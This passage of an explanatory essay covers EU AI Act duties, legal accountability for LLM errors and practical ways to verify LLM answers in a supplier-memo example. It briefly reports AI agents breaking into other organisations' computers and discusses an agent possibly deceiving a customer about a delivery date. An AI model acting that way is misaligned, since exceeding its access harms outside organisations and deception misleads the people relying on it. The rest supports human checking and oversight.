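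The European Commission's *Article 26* requires that the people a deployer assigns to oversee an AI system have training, support and the authority to act. The deployer must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, but only those it controls, and a company that uses a hosted model may control few of them.

Article 26 also lets financial institutions meet their monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules that already bind them. Financial supervisors have long dealt with opaque models. In Britain, outside the Act's territory, the Prudential Regulation Authority's statement SS1/23 on model risk has applied since May 2024 to banks that use internal models to calculate their capital. The Authority expects these banks to inventory their models, grade them by risk and have independent staff validate them. The statement's definition of a model includes some with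 qualitative output, so a bank could not exempt an LLM merely because it produces text.

The European Commission's *Article 86* gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a stand-alone high-risk system, except one used for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on them, and they must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide on agentliability-eu.pages.dev, notes that the right applies even when a person made the final decision, whereas the comparable article of EU data protection law covers only fully automated decisions. The deployer is supposed to base its explanation on the information the provider supplies under Article 13.

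That information isn't compulsory until December 2027. The July amendment did not postpone Article 86, but it did postpone the rules that classify systems as high-risk. It also exempts most systems already on the market before the new date unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Someone who demanded an explanation today could therefore be told that no system yet counts as high-risk, so the right probably has little practical effect so far.

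The supplier memo and much ordinary office use fall outside all four articles, although an LLM system for ranking job applicants would probably fall within them. The purchasing department's remaining obligations are mild. According to Data Protection Report (2026), all providers and deployers must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, whereas before July 2026 they had to ensure it. According to Reed Smith (2026), transparency rules have applied since 2 August 2026 to some AI output, including text on matters of public interest. The Act exempts such text from disclosure if a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. Published reports like Deloitte's can therefore go without a label if they meet these conditions, and no one has to reconstruct how the text was produced.

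### Does accountability require AI that people can examine?

In *Suspicious Minds*, an article for Lawfare, Cullen O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that AI which people cannot monitor undermines accountability, and that advances in capability must not reduce scrutability, meaning people's ability to examine what a system is doing and why. They are concerned more with AI agents than with memos. They begin with incidents from 2026 in which agents broke into other organisations' computers, including an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An earlier article, *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025), argued for designing agents to obey human laws.

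The case for scrutability is strongest where a legal judgment depends on state of mind. Suppose a purchasing agent tells a customer that the goods will arrive on the 10th, when B's latest message gave the 25th. A person who had read that message and lied might be guilty of fraud, while one who had overlooked it made a mistake. A readable and reasonably faithful chain of thought could help an investigator tell which of these the agent's conduct resembles, when the two might otherwise look identical.

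*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) argues that intent in law has always been more than a report on someone's inner states. Courts infer it from conduct, impute it and sometimes treat it as a useful fiction, in order to allocate blame and manage risk. If a court can find that a company intended something, it doesn't need to look inside a model to decide who should answer for what the model did.

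This reply refutes the claim that accountability is impossible without scrutable AI, but it is less convincing against the weaker claim that courts will make more mistakes. Judges can infer people's intent from their conduct partly because they know what people normally overlook. LLMs make errors that hardly any person would make, such as advising someone who wants to wash their car to walk to the car wash, so a glaring falsehood is weaker evidence of deception in a model than in a buyer.

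The law can avoid the question of intent by attaching liability to outcomes. Whoever publishes or acts on a false statement pays for the harm, and so has a reason to find out whether checking is worth the cost. *Moffatt* comes close to this, because although the tribunal required negligence, it found a lack of reasonable care without evidence of how the chatbot worked or how Air Canada had tested it. Someone can also owe compensation for harm without being to blame for it. In a forum discussion of *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, one participant compares AI to a dog that bites someone. Its owner should pay the medical bills, but the law shouldn't treat the owner as if they had bitten the victim on purpose. Likewise, the company might owe its customer compensation for a wrong delivery date even if the manager didn't act in bad faith.

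Charles (2026) points out in *The Real Problem with AI Might Be a Legal One* that a victim who sues for negligence generally has to connect the injury to the defendant's failure to take reasonable care. When several automated systems feed into one another, the evidence for that connection may never have been recorded. If one program extracts delivery times, another scores the suppliers and a third places the order, the customer may be able to prove the loss but not whose carelessness caused it.

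Courts can partly make up for missing evidence by assuming it would not have helped the party that failed to produce it. The tribunal did this when Air Canada produced no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been, and it accepted Moffatt's figure of C$380 per flight. A similar inference could give companies a reason to keep prompts, source documents and model versions. It works less well for evidence that never existed, such as a readable derivation of an LLM's answer, because the company isn't withholding anything.

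Some complaints are about the reasons for a decision rather than its result. A job applicant who suspects discrimination may find nothing false in the rejection, and the person hired may be good at the job. The applicant needs to know what influenced the model, but the developer's summary of the model's reasoning may leave that out. The employer could rerun the application under a different name to see whether the recommendation changes, if it has kept the prompt and the vendor still offers the same model.

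## How organisations can check answers without seeing their derivation

Verifying an answer means confirming it with evidence independent of the model's account. For example, a manager can look up the delivery time in supplier B's offer to verify that it meets the 30-day limit. If she asks the model instead, she only gets more text from the source she is trying to check.

Users often question an answer by going back to the model that produced it. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) classified 489,283 exchanges from two collections of chatbot conversations. When users replied to an answer they could have checked, they questioned or disputed it 28.7% of the time, including with messages such as "Are you sure?" The records don't show whether they also opened a link or searched elsewhere.

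Models can be bad at catching their own mistakes. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compared how well models corrected the same error in their own answer and in text from outside. They did much worse with their own, with an average gap of 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of the gap, so the models could often have made the correction but didn't. Models that reason at length tend to write such words unprompted and probably do better.

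Asking for a clearer justification doesn't help much either. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) measured whether models' justifications help people and automated raters tell right answers from wrong ones. Across seven models and five sets of questions, more training and larger models greatly improved accuracy, but the justifications became no more useful for spotting errors. Rewording them didn't help, but adding relevant information from outside the model did.

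Which outside evidence to look for depends on what may have gone wrong:

| Possible failure | Useful check | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or invented fact | Open the source and redo the sum | A true fact used for the wrong purpose |
| Surface cue | Change the cue and rerun the prompt | A cue nobody thought to change |
| Forgotten rule or drift | Start a new session, restate the rules, shorten the task | A rule missing from the restated list |
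| Error nobody anticipated | Ask a second model or an expert | An error the reviewer shares or is too tired to notice |
| Failure discovered months later | Consult saved prompts, sources, versions and edits | Anything nobody saved |

### Sources and sums

Suppose the memo puts the cost of B's offer at $49,800, for 1,200 units at $41.50 each. The multiplication is right, but the offer also charges $900 for freight, so the real cost is $50,700. Someone checking the memo will find the missing charge by starting from the offer, because recalculating from the memo's figures only confirms the wrong total.

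Checking a source means confirming that it exists, that it contains the claim, and that it is the current version. Software can check whether it exists. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested 53,090 web links that ten models and agents had cited. Depending on the model, 5% to 18% of the links didn't work. Between 3% and 13% of the links were both broken and missing from a large web archive, so they had probably never existed. Agents that write long research reports invented links more than twice as often as models that ran a simple search, so a long list of references doesn't show that a report is reliable.

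Rao and colleagues then gave three newer models a small program that tests links, and the share of dead links in the models' final answers fell below 1%. A smaller model used the same program but kept proposing links the program had already flagged.

A working link can lead to a page that doesn't support the sentence citing it. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traced errors in reports written by teams of agents. In one system, 84.7% of the errors in the final report came from the orchestrator, the agent that coordinates the others. About 31% of these errors were invented claims, and the rest were citation mistakes, such as a citation that didn't fully support its claim, so a link checker would pass many of these reports.

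Answers often contain no link to check. Biswas and Lin found wording that appealed to research, reports, experts or some other authority in 31.9% of the checkable answers, but a written-out web address in only 1.33%. The gap may have been smaller on screen, because the saved conversations don't preserve every source the product displayed. Still, a phrase like "according to the supplier's documentation" shouldn't reassure a manager who can't open that documentation.

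The organisation can require every figure in the memo to come with the sentence it was taken from and a page number. The analyst can then search the offer for that exact sentence, which takes seconds and needs no LLM. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) similarly argues that AI research agents should link each key claim to specific evidence. This approach suits prices and dates best. Even if a person had written the memo, B's offer would prove only that B promised delivery in 26 days, not that B will meet that deadline.

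### Changing one thing and running it again

Something irrelevant can determine the recommendation even when every fact in the memo is correct. Counterfactual tests can reveal this, such as rerunning the prompt without the remark about the purchasing director or with the three offers in a different order.

One run of each version isn't enough, because sampling alone can change the answer. Suppose the model recommends B in 18 of 20 runs with the remark and in 7 of 20 without it. Chance would very rarely produce a difference that large. A result of 12 against 9 could easily be chance, and the analyst would need more runs before drawing a conclusion. Few results are as clear as the drop from 26 errors to 1 after max and min were renamed.

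A company can also test its own standing instructions. In one case that Karvonen and colleagues investigated, a model that had been told to respond with "NO other text" invented a file name when the file it needed was missing. Without that instruction, it pointed out that the file was missing. A purchasing department that asks for "only the completed table", so that its software can read the result, may be suppressing warnings in the same way. It could add a column for problems and see whether the model reports any.

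These tests are cheap. Karvonen and colleagues found that another model could run a full investigation for less than a tenth of the cost of using Claude Opus. An analyst testing one suspicion needs only a few dozen runs.

Repeated runs can agree on a wrong answer. For *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked models trivia and science questions, sampled 15 further answers to each, and picked out the errors that the model repeated every time. A detector that relied on disagreement between answers worked well on errors that varied from run to run, but on the repeated errors it did about as well as guessing, and sometimes worse. Larger models made fewer of the varying errors but about as many repeated errors, or slightly more. So if five of 20 runs recommend A, the analyst has good reason to look closer, but even if all 20 recommend B, B may still be wrong.

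### New sessions, restated rules and shorter tasks

An agent that has worked on the purchase all week may no longer follow the 30-day rule. Restating the rule just before the agent writes its recommendation helps but isn't sufficient, since the agent in the inbox experiment by Wang and colleagues sometimes broke its rule even after a reminder. Enforcing a hard limit outside the model is safer, because a spreadsheet formula that rejects any delivery time above 30 days works the same way however long the agent has been working.

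Shorter tasks reduce the opportunity for drift. The analyst could use one session for each offer, ask for the same fields every time and compare the results in a final session. But each session then covers only part of the material. If B's discount applies only when the company also renews a maintenance contract, and the contract is in another file, the model may not connect the two in any session.

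A new session can also review the finished work. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted five errors in each of 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, and had Claude Opus 4.6 review them. The F1 score combines the share of planted errors found with the share of reported errors that matched a planted one. A review in a new session scored 28.6%, a single review in the session that had produced the work scored 27.1%, and a second review in that original session scored 21.7%. The difference between the new session and the single review was not statistically significant. A new session is therefore better than asking the same chat to look again, but Song's data don't establish that it is better than asking once. Reviews in new sessions still found only about 27% of the planted errors.

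Those reviewers saw only the finished piece, but a reviewer of the supplier memo who doesn't know about the 30-day limit can't notice that the memo ignores it. Song also tested new sessions that received the original request, and their score of 23.8% wasn't significantly lower. It is probably sensible to give the new session the rules and the offers but leave out the conversation that led to the memo and any assumptions that built up in it.

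### Asking a second model

A second model may catch what the first one missed if it makes different errors. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) had models from other developers review the same 30 pieces. One review by the original model in a new session plus one by another company's model found 56.7% of the planted errors on average, while two reviews by the original model found 42.7%. Even the best pair missed more than four errors in ten. Two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside reviewer, did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the advantage may come from adding a better reviewer as much as from adding a different one. A small, cheap outside model was no better than the original.

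A second model will often get right what the first got wrong, but when both are wrong, they tend to give the same wrong answer. Tan and colleagues report that a Llama model consistently repeated only 9.6% of a Qwen model's consistent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found substantial correlation between models' errors, especially when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. According to Song's summary of that research, two models on one leaderboard that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

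Suppose two models are each wrong on 5% of memos. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.25%. But if the second model is wrong on 30% of the memos that the first gets wrong, and makes the same mistake in 60% of those cases, they will agree on a wrong answer in 0.05 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.9% of memos. That is much lower than 5%, but several times higher than if their errors were independent.

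Checking answers with a different type of software may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared LLMs with models built specifically to make grading decisions. The LLMs repeated nearly all the confident errors of one such model, even when they reasoned at high effort. Some of those errors may reflect disagreement among the human graders rather than faults in the software.

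The wording of a request can greatly affect how many errors a model finds. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), two models found 12.1% of errors when asked for an ordinary review and 22.2% when told to verify. Neither found any cases where the text reversed a trend. Results are much better on narrower tasks. *A Two-Stage LLM Framework for Accessible and Verified XAI Explanations* (2026) used one LLM to put the output of technical explanation tools into plain language and another to check the result. Without the check, 59% to 77.8% of the explanations were accurate, depending on the model. The best pair reached a verification accuracy of 95.21%. This check was probably easier because the second model could compare the explanation with the data it was meant to describe. It is therefore better to ask a second model a specific question, such as "Does this page give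 B's delivery time as 26 days?", than to ask "Is there anything wrong with this memo?"

### Expert reviewers and how to keep them alert

An experienced buyer can notice facts that are missing from the prompt, such as supplier B shutting its factory every August. Rerunning the prompt would not reveal this. But experts have little time and can approve answers out of habit, so researchers have tried various ways to make people review more carefully.

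One method makes people stop and think before they can accept an answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work by Buçinca and colleagues in which such interruptions reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, although people found them annoying. The paper's own trial was less encouraging. In it, 214 people reviewed an AI system's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, another had to consider what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a control group did neither.

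People who looked for assumptions accepted faulty work less often than people who answered the what-if questions, but they didn't do significantly better than the control group. After adjustment for differences between participants and tasks, their odds of giving accurate feedback were lower than the control group's. The paper still recommends the assumption questions, which seems too generous given these results. Participants found the what-if questions more helpful, so a company that chose by asking its staff would have picked the wrong one. *Who Does What?* (2026) notes that such interruptions can worsen automation bias in some settings and cause "alert fatigue" among physicians.

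Organisations could also display how uncertain the model is. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight hard medical questions, each with an LLM's answer. Half of the answers were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty scores, and the others saw a score for the whole answer, each reasoning step or each word. Accuracy was 65.7% without the scores and between 61.7% and 64.8% with them, so the scores didn't help, though the differences were too small to show that they hurt.

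Participants who saw a score for each reasoning step opened links on 31.8% of the questions, compared with 55.7% in the group without scores. They seem to have treated the scores as a substitute for looking things up. Highlighting uncertain words made people agree with the model more often. The researchers suspect that the scores were part of the problem, since models are often overconfident when they are wrong.

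People also disagree about what a confidence score means. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was correct, and others as the proportion of the answer that was accurate. One assumed that high confidence meant the system had double-checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. In the paper's experiment with 5,151 people, confidence scores and source labels had small effects on how accurate and trustworthy an answer seemed. These effects disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right.

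There is better evidence for providing sources than for providing scores, since sources reduced reliance on wrong answers in the experiment by Kim and colleagues. But someone has to read the source, and a department can make that more likely by including the relevant page of the offer in the memo.

Reviewers may become less careful over months of approving similar work. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. Reviewers approved 27.9% of the code in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period. Reviewers may have stopped looking closely, or the agents may have improved. Yu and colleagues did not measure the code's quality, so both explanations remain possible.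 I lean towards the first because comments fell, although good code also needs fewer comments.

The evidence on whether reviewers tire within a single sitting is less clear. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), people's accuracy at recognising fake news fell from 71.2% over the first ten items to 60.9% over items 21 to 30, but this analysis was exploratory and didn't account for people dropping out. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) found no decline when people judged pairs of texts. There is firmer evidence that time pressure weakens review. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites research on patent examiners, who have fewer hours for each application after a promotion. They then search less, grant more patents, and grant patents that are less likely to be valid.

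### When a check is worth its cost

The earlier rule for when a check pays, e × d × L > c, also shows how much a reviewer's alertness matters. Suppose a careful reviewer catches 80% of errors (d), an undetected error costs $2,000 (L) and a review costs $15 (c). The review then pays whenever the error rate e is above

15 / (0.8 × 2,000) ≈ 0.94%

If tired reviewers catch only 40% of errors, the break-even error rate doubles to about 1.9%. At an error rate of 1.5%, their reviews lose the company money, while careful reviews at the same $15 each would save it money. The company would do better to have people review fewer memos properly than to give up on reviewing, as it might if it saw only the losses.

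The threshold depends heavily on the loss. If a mistake on an order costs $200, the threshold is 9.4%, so checking is probably a waste. If a mistake costs $50,000, it is about 0.04%, and the company should check even if the model is almost always right. A single rule for all memos will be wrong for many of them.

A second review is harder to justify than the first because fewer errors are left to find. If 3% of memos are wrong and the first reviewer catches 80% of those, 0.6% are still wrong. A second reviewer who is just as good would save 0.006 × 0.8 × $2,000 = $9.60 per memo, less than the $15 the review costs. For the $50,000 order, the second review would save $240. Both savings are smaller if the two reviewers tend to overlook the same errors.

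Reviewers also need enough time. Reviewing forty memos a day at 15 minutes each takes ten hours, which no manager has. If the company assigns them all to one person anyway, the reviews will get shorter and d will fall. The company would do better to decide openly which memos go unreviewed.

In Lijo's model (*Counting the Bandages*, 2026), a worker checks an answer until another minute of checking is no longer worth it. As the AI improves, the worker spends less time checking, but the same share of errors reaches the customer until the AI is so good that checking is no longer worthwhile at all. A department could therefore switch to a better LLM, finish its memos sooner and still receive as many complaints as before. Making checks easier, for example by attaching the source page, lets fewer errors through. The exact result, though not the basic trade-off, depends on assumptions about how quickly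 people find errors.

### Estimating the error rate

All of this assumes that the department knows the error rate, but it usually doesn't, and it shouldn't rely on guesses. Lijo had an AI reviewer check one-page briefs against company filings and told it how often the drafts were wrong. When the stated rate was ten times too low, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than it did with the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. This was a test of one AI model with the costs written into its prompt, so people may react less sharply, but an employee who hears that the new LLM "hardly ever makes mistakes" has a similar reason to stop checking.

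A sampling audit gives a better estimate. Every month, someone draws memos at random and checks them thoroughly against the offers, without the usual time pressure. The draw has to be random because the estimate will be too high if the auditor picks memos that look suspicious, and probably too low if analysts volunteer their own.

Suppose an audit of 200 memos finds four serious errors. The best estimate of the error rate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.6% to 5%. This range includes both of the thresholds above, so the audit doesn't settle whether to keep checking every memo. If the true rate is 0.6%, each careful check wastes about $5, but if it is 5%, each skipped check costs the department $65 on average, so the department should keep checking until it has more data. Too much trust is also the more expensive mistake in Lijo's model, where trusting the AI ten times too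 much costs nearly five times as much as trusting it ten times too little.

Stopping checks altogether requires far more evidence. In Lijo's main example, checking becomes unprofitable when the error rate is below 0.85%. To be 95% confident that the rate is that low, an organisation would need to audit 352 drafts and find no errors.

Auditors miss errors as well. If they catch 80% of errors and found four, there were probably five. The department can estimate d by planting errors, as Song did. It could put 50 altered memos through the normal review, and if the reviewers notice 20 of them, d is 0.4. It needs to keep a list of the alterations so that nobody orders from the wrong supplier because of an altered memo.

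### What to keep on file

Records determine how much anyone can find out about an error later, even though they don't catch it at the time. The first version of Song's *Cross-Context Review* reported that new sessions beat all three alternatives. Song later checked the records and found that, for one run of 30 reviews, 92% of the error descriptions appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files. The files contained no raw output from the model, so nobody could tell whether the descriptions were what it had originally produced. Without that run, only one of the three advantages was statistically significant.

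For a purchasing memo, a useful file would contain:

- the full prompt, including the company's standing instructions
- the offers themselves, because a linked document can change
- the model's name, version and reasoning setting, and the date
- every answer, including any that the analyst rejected
- the changes people made before approval, and who checked which figures

Rejected answers are easy to forget but can be the most revealing. If the model recommended A twice before it recommended B, the manager should know. Saving the model version also matters because the name on the screen may refer to several versions over a year. Even Song's records show only which model the software requested, not which one produced the answer.

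An activity log can't replace this, because it may show that an agent opened B's offer at 10:42 but not which sentence the figure of 26 days came from. Keeping everything forever isn't sensible, since offers contain confidential prices. The company can set a retention period that covers the contract and any legal duties.

### Rebuilding trust

After a bad memo, a department gains more from an instruction such as "compare every delivery time with the offer" than from a general warning to "be careful with AI". *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 people in the United States. Respondents disliked general statements that AI makes mistakes and reacted better to guidance on checking results. Most already knew about the mistakes, with 70% saying that generative AI makes them at least sometimes. Banning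 the LLM is likely to lead employees to hide their use of it.

Rules on permitted uses should be equally specific. The department could allow an LLM to extract figures and draft comparisons, require a source page for each figure, and leave the choice between suppliers of similar quality to a buyer. Explicitly encouraging the permitted uses may also reduce the loss of trust that employees face for using AI.

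Disclosure should cover the checking as well as the tool. A manager who reads only "Written with AI" learns very little about whether to sign. A more useful note might read: "Drafted with an LLM. I compared prices and delivery times with the offers of 3 March. I did not check the warranty terms." If she has limited time, she can then start with the warranty terms. Whether such a note also reduces the trust penalty is an open question, but she can at least judge the analyst by the checking and not only by the use of AI.

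Nobody will write the last sentence of that note, or report an error, if it gets them into trouble. An analyst who discovers a wrong delivery time after approval should be able to report it without losing a bonus, and the department should record the type of error and how many memos it has processed since the previous error. Warren and colleagues' experiment suggests that this matters more than labels on the screen, since their labels stopped having any effect once people knew whether the answer was right. A record of correct and incorrect memos gives people that knowledge directly.

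Finally, organisations need people who can still judge the work themselves. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends that people regularly do the underlying task without AI, switch between assisted and unassisted work, and receive training in the errors to expect. It also suggests tracking how long reviews take and how often reviewers disagree with the AI. Yu and colleagues propose rotating reviewers and having a second person check long runs of approvals. These proposals are reasonable, but neither paper tested whether they work. Review times and disagreement rates also need careful interpretation, because a reviewer who rejects nothing for a month may have stopped reading or may have received only good memos, and the organisation can find out which only through an audit.

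Users may welcome ways to check an LLM's answers. *From keywords to semantics* (Halstead, Green and colleagues, 2025) reports on focus groups with 27 researchers and data specialists about using LLMs to find datasets. Participants wanted training, transparency and a way to validate what the LLM found. They also wanted to see the search results and choose a dataset themselves.

### Checking the supplier memo

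The analyst first checks the facts. For each supplier, she adds to the memo the page of the offer that states the price and delivery time, then recalculates the totals, including freight, in a spreadsheet. This takes perhaps 15 minutes. If the memo claims that supplier A meets the 30-day limit, the page showing 34 days will reveal the error, whether it came from a misleading heading, a lost rule or invention.

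Next, the analyst removes the remark about the purchasing director and reverses the order of the offers, one change at a time, and runs each version 20 times. A script can do this while the analyst checks the figures. In a new session, the analyst then gives the model the offers and the company's purchasing rules, but not the earlier conversation, and asks it to list how each supplier does on each rule, with a quotation for every entry. The analyst writes the list of rules from the purchasing policy, because a list the model compiled from its own summary could have the same gap as the memo.

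For a $50,000 order, further checks are probably not worthwhile. For a five-year contract, the department could put narrow questions to a model from a different developer and ask for the opinion of a buyer who has worked with these suppliers. The buyer should give that opinion before reading the memo, so that the recommendation doesn't influence it. The analyst saves the prompts, offers and answers, with a note of what has and hasn't been checked.

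The manager checks B's 26 days in the attached pages and reads the results of the reruns. If the model still recommends B in nearly every run, she has good evidence that B meets the requirements and that neither the remark nor the order of the offers determined the recommendation. She still has to judge whether B will keep its promise, which she can do better from B's past deliveries than from any memo. If B wins only when the remark is in the prompt, the recommendation gives her no reason to prefer B. She then has to decide whether anything C offers is worth paying 9% more.
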